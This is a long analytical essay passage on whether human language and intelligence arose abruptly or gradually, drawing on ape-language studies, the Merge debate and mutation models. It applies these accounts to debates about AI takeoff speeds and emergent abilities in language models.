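Since the 1960s, researchers have also tried to teach apes language. In the 1970s, the psychologist Herbert Terrace and his team taught signs to Nim, a young chimpanzee raised among people. Nim often produced several signs in a row, which the team at first took for simple sentences. When they studied recordings, they found that he was often copying signs his teacher had just made. His longer strings mostly repeated the same few signs, whereas a child's longer sentences contain more information than the shorter ones. Terrace concluded that Nim had not learned grammar. Critics blamed the training, which relied on drills and a succession of teachers.

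Poor training alone does not explain Nim's results, because the home signers' gestures developed grammatical regularities even though nobody taught them any signs. This supports the uniqueness claim, but it does not show which ability or motive Nim lacked.

Kanzi, the bonobo trained on a symbol keyboard, made more progress in understanding speech than in producing messages. He carried out unfamiliar spoken requests about as well overall as a two-year-old girl.

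Near the end of his life, Kanzi also took part in a test of pretending. Bastos and Krupenye (2026), in *Evidence for representation of pretend objects by Kanzi, a language trained bonobo*, wanted to know whether he could keep track of something that was not there. *A bonobo tracks imaginary juice* describes the procedure:

1. A researcher tipped an empty pitcher over two empty cups, as if filling them.
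2. She "emptied" one cup back into the pitcher.
3. She asked Kanzi where the juice was.

Particle.news' *Bonobo Kanzi Shown to Track Pretend Objects in Rigorous Science Study* reports that Kanzi was right 68 to 69 per cent of the time with imaginary juice and grapes, where guessing would give 50. He was not rewarded for correct answers. When offered a choice between real and pretend juice, he took the real juice 77.8 per cent of the time, so he did not simply believe that the empty cups were full.

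Bastos and Krupenye say they excluded the main alternative explanations. But Kanzi had seen people pour drinks all his life, and he may have habitually ignored whichever cup someone had just emptied. Live Science's *Kanzi the bonobo could play pretend* points out that he followed a pretence people had set up but did not create one himself. The psychologist Paul Harris told Live Science that it would be a big leap to compare this with two-year-olds, who routinely drink from empty cups in play.

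The study also does not show what Kanzi's training did for him. Bastos and Krupenye think the ability goes back six to nine million years, to an ancestor that humans share with other apes. In that case, language training may only have made it possible to test him for it. Alternatively, years of using symbols for absent things may have taught him to think about such things. Kanzi died in March 2025, and Mongabay's *A bonobo named Kanzi could play pretend, challenging ideas about animal imaginations* (2026) reports that researchers hope to test apes without his training. If those apes pass a version of the test that needs no words, the first explanation will be more likely.

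The evidence that symbols can help with relations is firmer. Fedorenko and colleagues mention studies in which children or other primates learned a symbol for a concept such as "same" and then succeeded at some relational tasks. Humans had to supply the symbols, but an ape with tokens for "same" and "different" could label each card and then match the labels. This makes the problem easier by turning a comparison of relations into a comparison of objects.

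### A language with one speaker

When the deaf children in Managua met, they turned their separate gestures into a shared language, and younger children made it richer. Signing chimpanzees have also lived in groups, but nobody has reported anything comparable. The children had abilities or motives that the apes lacked, but they also needed one another to create the language.

Home signers lack a full community of signers, yet they can create a structured way of communicating, earn a living, understand what others see and know that every set has an exact number. People learn the list of number words from others, and probably get some of their practice at thinking about beliefs from them too. Cohort 1 had each other and still had few signs for thoughts, so having companions was not enough to provide all of this at once. Evidence from aphasia suggests that a person who has acquired these skills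 can keep many of them even if she loses the language through which she learned them.

Fedorenko and colleagues doubt that humans could have succeeded as they have without the accumulated culture that language made possible. This supports the claim that shared language explains human success much better than it supports the same claim about language as a private medium of thought. If Merge first appeared in a few people and served their thinking, as Berwick and Chomsky propose, those people would have had no counting words and no older speakers to learn from. Home signers are probably the nearest living comparison, though they have the advantage of growing up among people who already have money, tools and schools.

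## Can gradual change have abrupt effects?

Berwick and Chomsky propose that Merge first appeared in a few people, partly because they think it could not have arrived in stages. But a mental capacity can appear all at once and make little difference to how people live for thousands of years, and one that grows slowly can produce large effects quite quickly.

### The argument against half-Merge

In *Language evolution and complexity considerations*, Martins and Boeckx (2019) quote the central claim of Berwick and Chomsky's *Why Only Us*: "there can be no series of small steps that leads to infinite yield". A speaker who can nest clauses three deep is no closer to unlimited nesting than one who stops at two, just as a million is no closer to infinity than ten. Berwick and Chomsky infer that a small rewiring of the brain produced Merge in one step.

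Huybregts (2019), in *Infinite Generation of Language Unreachable From a Stepwise Approach*, supports them with a toy language whose only word is "a". Two rules generate all its sentences:

- A sentence can be "a".
- A sentence can be "a" followed by another sentence.

The language therefore includes "a a", "a a a" and so on. Huybregts needs nine rules to limit sentences to five words, because the grammar has to track how many more words a sentence can have. Even a plain list of the five sentences takes five rules. He concludes that a limited language is more complex than an unlimited one and so cannot have been an earlier stage.

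But a shorter definition does not always describe an easier first step. "Add two numbers below ten" is a longer instruction than "add two numbers", yet children master it first. A limit also doesn't need its own rule. Someone with Huybregts's two rules and room in memory for five words would stop at five, and would reach six if their memory improved. *A bounded hierarchy framework for the evolution of syntax* proposes a similar history, in which our ancestors could nest only to a limited depth, and improvements in memory, attention and self-control gradually let them nest more deeply.

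### A simple operation with a complicated history

Martins and Boeckx object that a simple operation can have a complicated history. They use David Marr's distinction between what a system computes, the procedure it follows and the physical machinery that carries it out. Merge describes what is computed, and the machinery may have taken many genetic changes to evolve. Half of Merge is hard to imagine, but so is half-walking on two legs, and that doesn't mean one mutation made our ancestors walk upright. Martins and Boeckx also say they know of no new behaviour in any species that came from a single mutation.

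In *All or nothing*, Berwick and Chomsky (2019) agree that the simplicity of an operation does not in general determine how many steps it took to evolve, and say they never claimed otherwise. They also agree that many steps came before Merge. They maintain only that Merge itself, which forms a set of two items, has no simpler parts.

Martins and Boeckx sketched a two-step history, though they did not claim that evolution followed it. In it, people first combined separate items, as in "the book", which is enough for nested sentences. Later they could also reuse an item from inside a phrase, as when "what" moves to the front of a question. Martins and Boeckx linked this second ability to sentences whose connections cross. In Swiss German, "we helped Hans paint the house" has the order "we Hans the house helped paint", so the link between "Hans" and "helped" crosses the one between "the house"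 and "paint".

Berwick and Chomsky answer that moving items also produces nested connections, even in "where are you going". They add that the ranking of grammars that the proposal relies on applies to strings of words, whereas Merge builds unordered sets. These are good objections to the sketch. Berwick and Chomsky also argue that each of the two steps is Merge with an extra condition, and so more complex than Merge. Here they again treat the shorter definition as the more likely starting point.

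*Minimalism in the Light of Biology* suggests a different way to divide Merge, separating the ability to combine two items from the ability to repeat the operation. Someone might be able to join "old" and "letters" without being able to put the result into a larger phrase. Berwick and Chomsky could object that this would not be Merge, but that objection is only about the name. In a reply to *Unbounded Merge* (2019), a letter in the science review *Inference*, they reject Jackendoff's similar proposal that people first strung items together without any layers, because they see no way to get from such an operation to Merge.

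Both sides could accept that many changes prepared the brain and one more completed the system. A bridge is built gradually, but people can cross it only once the last section is in place. *Syntax Evolution* (2015) describes such a history, in which words, sentences and the means of interpreting them came one after another. In this account, creativity increased suddenly at the last step, when humans became able in principle to carry out any computation.

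### A small change to a circuit

Berwick and Chomsky give an example of a small change with a large effect in *The Siege of Paris*, published in *Inference*. Four boxes in a row hold data and pass it along, so the first item to enter is the first to leave. Extra wiring lets the data move back too, so the last item to enter can leave first, which suits the processing of nested brackets.

In a letter, *A Slight Alteration* (2019), Philip Pilkington counted about ten changes to each box, or 40 in all, and pointed out that a single wrong connection would break the circuit. Berwick and Chomsky replied that the example was "a kind of existence proof", not a proposal about how language evolved. The example still shows how a capacity can be partly abrupt and partly gradual. The new order of retrieval appears all at once, but four boxes can track only four open brackets, so greater depth requires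 more boxes.

*The Emergence of Hierarchical Structure in Human Language* explains unlimited nesting as the result of combining two limited systems. One supplies content words such as "John" and "book", which cannot combine directly. The other supplies grammatical elements such as the "'s" in "John's book", and allows only one layer of structure. If each system can contain material from the other, they can alternate without end. The two systems could have evolved gradually even if connecting them suddenly made nesting unlimited.

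### One large mutation or several smaller ones?

Berwick and Chomsky also argued that there was too little time for several mutations to spread. De Boer, Thompson and colleagues tested this with a mathematical model in *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language* (2020), accepting all of Berwick and Chomsky's assumptions for the sake of argument. They allowed about 100,000 years and an effective population (roughly, the number of people who breed) of at most 15,000. In the model, one copy of the mutation gave its full benefit. A person benefited even if nobody else had the mutation, because Merge was supposed to help people think rather than talk. The mutation could at most double the number of a person's offspring.

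A mutation has to occur and then spread to everyone. If *s* is the proportional increase in offspring, the model gives approximately:

Chance that a beneficial mutation is at least as large as *s* = e^(−30*s*)

Chance that a mutation of size *s* spreads to everyone = 1 − e^(−2*s*/(2+*s*))

Three values of *s* show how the two chances change:

| Increase in offspring | Chance that a beneficial mutation is at least this large | Chance that one of this size spreads |
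|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 9% |
| 30% | 1 in 8,000 | 23% |
| 100% | 1 in 10 trillion | 49% |

A mutation that doubles the number of offspring is about five times as likely to spread as one that adds 10 per cent, but it is so rare that this advantage makes little difference. De Boer and colleagues then simulated successful mutations until their benefits added up to 100 per cent. Almost every run included at least one mutation that added between 10 and 40 per cent. The formulas imply an average benefit of about 6 per cent, so about 16 mutations would match the benefit of the single large one. Several mutations could spread at once, so time was not an obstacle.

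The size of the mutations is the least certain part of the model. The estimate comes from a small set of experiments on viruses, and nobody knows how well those represent changes to human brains. However, De Boer and colleagues chose a figure that favoured large mutations more than the virus data did.

They also assumed that every small mutation was useful by itself. If Merge has no useful parts, its benefits would not have helped the small mutations spread. Their final simulation also left out a problem for gradual theories based on communication. A better talker gains little while nobody else can understand the improvement, and de Boer and colleagues found that this makes a mutation much less likely to spread.

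The model measures a mutation by how many more offspring it gives people, not by how much it changes their mental abilities. Merge could have appeared all at once and given the first people who had it only 5 per cent more children. By the model's formula, more than a fifth of beneficial mutations give at least that large an advantage. The results are therefore a good argument against a sudden, enormous advantage, but not against a sudden capacity. A supporter of Merge could accept the smaller advantage, but would then have to explain how Merge later came to matter so much.

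### How steady improvement can look like a threshold

Suppose that making a boat takes 20 steps and a mistake at any of them ruins it. If the builder gets each step right with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, the chance of finishing the boat is *p*²⁰. A three-step task is less demanding:

| Reliability per step | Success with 3 steps | Success with 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 51% | 1.2% |
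| 95% | 86% | 36% |
| 99% | 97% | 82% |

At 80 per cent reliability per step, the builder finishes about one boat in 87 attempts, and people might reasonably conclude that he cannot build boats. At 99 per cent, he finishes about four in five. He has become more reliable at every step without acquiring a new ability, but someone who saw only the finished boats could easily think he had crossed a threshold. Success at the three-step task rises much more gently over the same range.

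The curve is less steep if people can correct their mistakes. A builder who gets 80 per cent of steps right, but notices and repairs half of his mistakes in time, does as well as one who gets 90 per cent right. His chance of success rises from 1.2 to 12 per cent.

Abilities can also multiply one another's effects. Suppose the number of things a girl learns from others equals the number of people she can learn from, times the number of lessons each gives her, times the share she remembers. With five people, four lessons each and a quarter remembered, she learns five things. Doubling all three gives ten people, eight lessons each and half remembered, so she learns 40 things, eight times as many. Improving each by 26 per cent would double the total.

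A researcher who noticed only the improvement in her memory might credit it with the whole increase. Any theory that explains human power by one capacity risks the same mistake, because convergence could have large effects without any large cause. But the calculation depends on the abilities multiplying. If their contributions added up instead, doubling all three would only double the total.

### Would partial abilities have been useful?

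Gradual evolution also requires the early stages to be useful. A speaker who cannot nest clauses can warn people that the river is high. With one level of nesting, she can tell them that Ben thinks it is low, and with two, that Ann knows Ben thinks so. Each level lets her say something useful, even if she cannot nest clauses indefinitely.

In *Infinitely productive language can arise from chance under communicative pressure*, Piantadosi and Fedorenko suggest why the limit might disappear anyway. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a language is more likely to be infinite the more signals it has. People might have needed only more messages and ended up with a system that had no limit. Huybregts thinks the proof fails and that unlimited systems don't need communicative pressure to arise, because they are the default. Either way, people could have acquired unlimited nesting without ever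 benefiting from the lack of a limit.

Common ground can be partial too. Two hunters might understand each other's pointing during a hunt they began together, but not a stranger's pointing or pointing that refers to last year's hunt. One hunter might know that his partner saw the tracks without realising that his partner knows he knows. He could still save time by not pointing them out.

A small vocabulary is also useful, and its value can grow faster than its size. Fifty words give up to 2,500 ordered pairs, and 100 words give up to 10,000. Many pairs would be useless, but doubling the vocabulary could still much more than double what people can say.

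If a partial form of an ability is useful, the ability could have evolved gradually. This doesn't show that it did, but it weakens the argument that the ability must have appeared abruptly.

### How could researchers tell a step from a steep curve?

No living species is intermediate between apes and humans, so researchers cannot study an animal with half the human capacity. Archaeologists can study what extinct humans made, but these objects are more direct evidence of a capacity's effects than of the capacity itself. Martins and Boeckx point out that signs of modern thinking appear at different times and places, and that archaeologists now attribute some of them to other human species. That counts against a sudden cultural revolution, but a capacity that arrived in one step could also have had scattered and delayed effects.

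In *The Siege of Paris*, Berwick and Chomsky place the origin of language's basic property between 300,000 and 200,000 years ago, partly because the San people of southern Africa, who have full human language, separated from other populations between 200,000 and 125,000 years ago. They date the earliest known drawings to about 80,000 years ago. If both of their dates are right, the capacity for language arose at least 120,000 years before the drawings that are evidence of it.

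Archaeologists could learn more by estimating how many steps in making each tool depended on earlier ones than by counting tools. A slow increase in that number would suggest that planning or teaching improved gradually. A sudden increase across many crafts would be harder to interpret, because a new way of teaching could cause it without any genetic change.

Experiments on living apes could vary the length of a task. An ape that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time should finish two steps 64 per cent of the time, five steps 33 per cent and ten steps 11 per cent. An ape that lacks an ability altogether should fail even the shortest task that requires it, however much help it gets with memory. This would show whether apes have some of the ability today, but not whether our ancestors acquired the rest gradually.

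Genetics might help show whether the ability to nest grew gradually or appeared in a single step. If researchers found many genes that affect how deeply people can nest, and could date the human version of each, dates spread over a million years would favour gradual growth. Finding one mutation that abolishes nesting but leaves memory and vocabulary intact would be weaker evidence for a single step than it might seem, because one mutation can disable an ability that took many genetic changes to evolve.

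## What each account implies for thresholds in AI

People who forecast AI have argued for years about the difference between humans and apes, because it is the only known case of a species building a technological civilisation while its closest relatives did not. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* begins its history of the dispute with a 2008 debate between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Hanson expected AI to change the world gradually, through a long series of inventions like those of the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions. Yudkowsky thinks the change could be sudden, partly because of what happened to humans.

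### A small change from apes

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) returned to the human case in a long written exchange. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects fast but fairly continuous progress. Yudkowsky's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection works by adding genes, and it cannot have added very many since the split from chimpanzees.
2. Those genes spread because they helped with the tasks of the time, such as chipping handaxes and outwitting other people.
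3. The same kind of brain later mastered chemistry, metallurgy and nuclear physics, which had played no part in its evolution.
4. Some small change to an ape-like mind must therefore improve it in many subjects at once.

Yudkowsky argues that a small change in design can produce a large gain in capability. He says chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of the human "brain tech" but less than 10 per cent of the human effect on the environment. Similarly, an AI system might have nearly everything a powerful one needs and still achieve little. The 95 per cent figure is an illustration, since nobody has a way to measure it.

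Step 4 needs more support. The people who built the first nuclear plant could draw on thousands of years of other people's discoveries. A small genetic change might only have made humans better at learning from one another, and the knowledge they accumulated could explain their later achievements. Yudkowsky accepts that humans also needed new ways of thinking that required no new brain hardware, so the dispute is partly about how much those ways of thinking contributed.

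Yudkowsky's earlier paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) gives a separate argument based on energy. The human brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. If a mutation had let it do the same work with 19 per cent, and extra thinking brought little further benefit, selection would have favoured a smaller brain. Brains in the human line grew instead, so he infers that both better thinking and larger brains continued to bring a net benefit.

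That inference is reasonable, but the benefit of larger brains may have come from learning from other people. A good memory is more useful to someone whose neighbours know a lot. The growth of brains would then be evidence of high returns to intelligence within a society that was accumulating knowledge, and weaker evidence about a mind improving alone.

### What evolution was selecting for

Christiano replies that evolution was not optimizing for technology. Chimpanzees would have gained little from being slightly better at science or at building on one another's knowledge, so simple changes that would have improved those skills could go unused for millions of years. Once those skills gave an advantage, they could improve quickly. AI developers, by contrast, aim at useful systems from the start, so they should find such changes along the way.

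Christiano thinks AI development resembles the work of a horse breeder who has always selected for speed and whose horses improve steadily. A breeder who switched to speed after a century of selecting for coat colour would instead see her horses suddenly start getting faster. The progress Christiano expects would still be very fast by most people's standards. He predicts that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

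Yudkowsky calls this an argument from ignorance. He says it gives a reason why the human curve might mislead us but does not show what the curve for AI looks like. If there is a mechanism that works across many subjects, developers could still find it late.

The entry *Changing selection pressures argument* in an online wiki says that Christiano first made this argument in 2018 and that Richard Ngo named it in 2020. Ngo examined it in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* and found it plausible but far from fully convincing. He thought it about as likely as not that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture. One alternative is that culture becomes useful abruptly, whatever selection is aiming at. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, then:

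Average number of learners up to the first who gets it wrong = 1 / (1 − *p*)

The skill reaches 10 learners at 90 per cent copying accuracy, 20 at 95 per cent and 100 at 99 per cent. The last few improvements in copying make the most difference, so even a breeder who had selected chimpanzees for culture from the beginning might have seen little result for a long time.

Ngo also doubted that developers would always notice simple and powerful changes, giving this a 30 per cent chance. AI researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book critical of them. Such a delay could make the eventual jump larger, because an idea found late can be run immediately on much bigger computers. But Ngo pointed out that people can make up for whatever a machine lacks. A chimpanzee has to manage every part of its life, but an AI system that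 is bad at planning can be useful to someone who plans for it. This is a good reason to expect the economic effects of AI to be smoother than the underlying progress.

### Learning that dies with the learner

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that humans jumped ahead because culture let them pass on some of what they learned. In other animals, most learning is lost at death and only genes carry over. Pope supposes that a brain changes twice a second, or about 1.2 billion times in 20 years, while evolution takes one step per generation. If only one ten-thousandth of this learning reached the next generation, culture would still advance about 100,000 times faster than genes.

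This calculation counts a change in one brain as roughly equal to a generation of natural selection, and there is no good reason to think the two are comparable. But the explanation does not depend on the resulting figure.

Pope argues that AI developers have no such bottleneck to remove. They put most of their computing into training one large model, rather than running billions of steps of learning, throwing away the result and keeping only a slight change to the design. He concludes that human evolution is no evidence for a similar jump in AI.

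That conclusion is a little too strong. When a language model works something out during a task, the result is usually lost unless software saves it or developers train a model on it. Better ways of keeping such results could remove a smaller version of the same bottleneck. The effect would probably be less dramatic than it was for humans, because models already start with much of what people have written.

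### One general ability, or more to learn from?

*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, an essay on AI risk, defends the all-or-none claim for general intelligence. It compares general intelligence to Turing-completeness, a computing system's ability to run any program given enough time and memory. A system either has this ability or lacks it, and the essay argues that the same is true of a mind's ability to understand any new subject and plan with what it has understood.

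Someone who had forgotten tic-tac-toe could hear the rules, think for an hour and then beat an opponent who moves at random, without playing a practice game. According to the essay, this takes a general ability to plan with new ideas, which animals lack. A critic in the discussion under the essay thought language and culture could explain the difference. Computers became Turing-complete decades ago without becoming generally intelligent, so a general architecture does not achieve much by itself. Other animals may have similar machinery but less to run on it. Nobody can explain the rules of a game to most animals, so their failure to play from a description is weak evidence that they can't plan. Kanzi, who could follow unfamiliar spoken requests, would have been a better subject.

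If apes have the machinery, though, we still have to explain why they have so little culture. One suggestion is that the first species to master language takes over before a second can appear. But that would not stop other species from evolving partial language. A small bird with a hundredth of human language could not have taken over the world, and humans would have had no reason to exterminate it. So if a little language were useful and easy to evolve, we might expect to find such species. Ngo's point about copying could explain why we don't, since traditions that soon die out bring little benefit. But gradual theories can't rely on it too heavily, because they require the early stages of language to have been useful.

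The essay also says that a general ability could appear all at once but take time to show its effects, just as *Homo sapiens* hunted and gathered for thousands of years before building cities. This makes the claim consistent with the human record but difficult to test on machines, because a gradual rise in a model's performance would be compatible with a sudden change inside it.

### What the six accounts predict

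None of the six accounts started as a theory of AI, so what follows is an attempt to work out what they imply.

AI models did not gain broad power when they became fluent in recursive syntax, so recursive syntax alone was not enough for it. GPT-4 was already writing long, grammatical and heavily nested sentences in March 2023. Three years later, the best frontier models scored below 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 when the ARC Prize Foundation released it. The test is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that come without instructions, and people can solve all of them.

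Berwick and Chomsky could reply that language models do not have Merge and only imitate the sentences of people who do. The models' failures would then not count against Merge, but their successes would be hard to explain, because systems without Merge would have learned to write programs and solve mathematical problems. A supporter would have to say that the models rely on what people have produced using Merge. The theory would then be about the origin of human knowledge and would make no clear prediction about machines.

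Tomasello's theory suggests looking for a threshold in what AI systems do together. AI agents can exchange messages, but shared intentionality also requires a joint goal and common ground. Copies of one model might have a substitute for common ground, because they had the same training and each can partly predict what information the others have. They may also overlook the same things.

One test would be to give the same total computing power to two groups of agents, one that can communicate and one that cannot, and have later groups of each kind start from the work earlier ones left behind. If only the communicating agents kept improving on their predecessors' work, they would have something like the ratchet effect. Most tests examine one system at a time and would miss a threshold of this kind.

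If the recursive-thought account is right, a model that had acquired unlimited nesting should solve problems with more layers than any in its training, until it ran out of memory. It should also recognise the same relations in unfamiliar material. If the ability is all-or-none, success on such problems should spread quickly from one subject to another. If models instead improve on arithmetic, then on maps, then on stories about what people believe, with long delays between them, they are more likely to be learning separate skills.

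On Heyes's account, models may inherit cognitive gadgets from text. People have written down millions of worked sums and conversations about what others think, so a model could learn from them without the long history that produced them. But it might learn only what the results look like. Researchers could remove every passage about thoughts and beliefs from a model's training text, much as Yang and colleagues removed the direct evidence for rules of grammar. If the model then failed false-belief tests but still reasoned well about other things, that would suggest that a model normally learns mindreading from those passages.

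On Heyes's account, AI models should gain abilities separately, depending on what their training text contains. The account also gives a reason to expect slower progress once models have absorbed the gadgets that people already have, because going further would require gadgets that nobody has written down, and the models or their developers would have to invent them.

Cantlon and Piantadosi's account predicts that giving the same design more capacity will steadily improve it at many tasks, without a separate breakthrough for each. Comparisons of commercial models are a poor test, because companies change the size, the training text and the methods together. A cleaner test would vary size alone. A small design change that made a model much better at, say, social tasks, without changing its size or memory, would be evidence against the account.

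The convergence account predicts a jump in ability when the last missing part is added. A model that reasons well but keeps no record of what it did ten minutes earlier will fail at long projects, and adding a good memory might greatly improve its results. The same memory would do little for a model that reasoned badly. Because the effect of an addition depends on what the model already has, supporters of the account would have to name the missing part beforehand, or they could explain any jump after it happened.

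### Jumps that came from the scoring

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called abilities "emergent" if smaller language models lacked them and larger ones had them. On some arithmetic tasks, for example, scores stayed near zero over a wide range of model sizes, then rose steeply. These results looked like thresholds and seemed hard to predict from the performance of smaller models.

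Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring had often produced the jump. If an answer counts only when every digit is right, a model that gets steadily better at single digits seems to improve suddenly. When the researchers gave credit for partly correct answers, improvement on the arithmetic tasks looked much smoother. In one large collection of tests, more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities had appeared under just two scoring methods, neither of which gave credit for a near miss. The researchers also made image-recognition networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough score.

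Their reply weakens the all-or-none claim for these abilities, but it has less to do with the power claim. An engineer who needs the right total can't use a sum with only four of its five digits correct. The strict score may therefore be a fair guide to when people can use a model, even if it is misleading about what is happening inside it.

### A steady index and a steep test

More recent figures show the same contrast. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into its Capabilities Index. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the index rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before. The faster growth has been fairly steady, without an obvious jump, but scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose steeply within months of the test's release.

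These results do not contradict each other. An index built from many tests moves only a little when one of them changes, so it can hide a real jump in a particular ability. A single test can exaggerate a jump if each puzzle requires several correct inferences in a row. The index's points are also statistical units, so an increase from 150 to 160 need not add as much practical power as one from 130 to 140.

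The index's steady growth fits the capacity account fairly well, but this is weak evidence because most of the other accounts could explain it too. The faster growth after April 2024 gives less support to the idea that scale alone is responsible, because developers were also starting to train models to reason at length before answering. Nobody can separate the effects of scale and reasoning training using the index.

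The rise in scores on ARC-AGI-3 is evidence against the view that language models could never handle unfamiliar puzzles. It does not show whether they acquired a new general ability. Companies may have trained their models on similar puzzles once the test became prominent, in which case progress was fast partly because developers had started trying to improve at it. That would be a small-scale version of the change Christiano described in human evolution. He thought no such change would happen across AI development as a whole, and one test is not enough to show that he was wrong, but it may happen repeatedly for particular skills.

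### Above the human level

Even if a threshold separates apes from humans, there may not be another one above humans. In *Do any humans have the general-intelligence property?*, part of the discussion under the essay on general intelligence, a critic accepts for the sake of argument that such an ability is all-or-none, but argues that the jump it causes could still end at or below the human level. The reply is that there is no reason for a machine to stop exactly where humans did, which is true but doesn't establish where a machine would stop.

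None of the six accounts settles whether AI could make a further jump beyond humans. Merge already allows unlimited nesting, so a machine could not improve on it in that respect. A machine might apply recursive thought to larger problems, but this would be an advantage of memory or speed. AI agents could share goals in bigger groups than people can, and whether that produced a sudden change would depend on how well the groups worked. New cognitive gadgets might be as important as writing, or only slightly better than the old ones. Cantlon and Piantadosi think enough differences of degree become differences in kind, but their theory does not predict how much extra capacity the next such difference would require. On the convergence account, a further jump would require adding a part that humans lack, and nobody has identified one.

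The evidence is also thin because, as Yudkowsky acknowledges in his 2013 paper, all the most impressive returns to intelligence come from one species. He also notes a selection effect, since observers can only find themselves on planets where intelligence evolved. We therefore cannot tell from our own existence whether the change from apes to humans was easy or extraordinarily lucky. Language models also learn differently from any of our ancestors, because they start with a large part of the written record of another species.

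Yudkowsky and Pope both think AI could progress abruptly because AI systems could help design better AI systems, which could then help more, a feedback loop with no counterpart in apes. Yudkowsky expects a self-improving system either to stall without outside help or to accelerate, with few cases in between. Pope allows that this feedback could make progress fast, but expects a smaller jump than the one culture gave humans. The outcome depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier by more than the remaining problems get harder. Researchers can study this by measuring how much human and machine work each gain requires.
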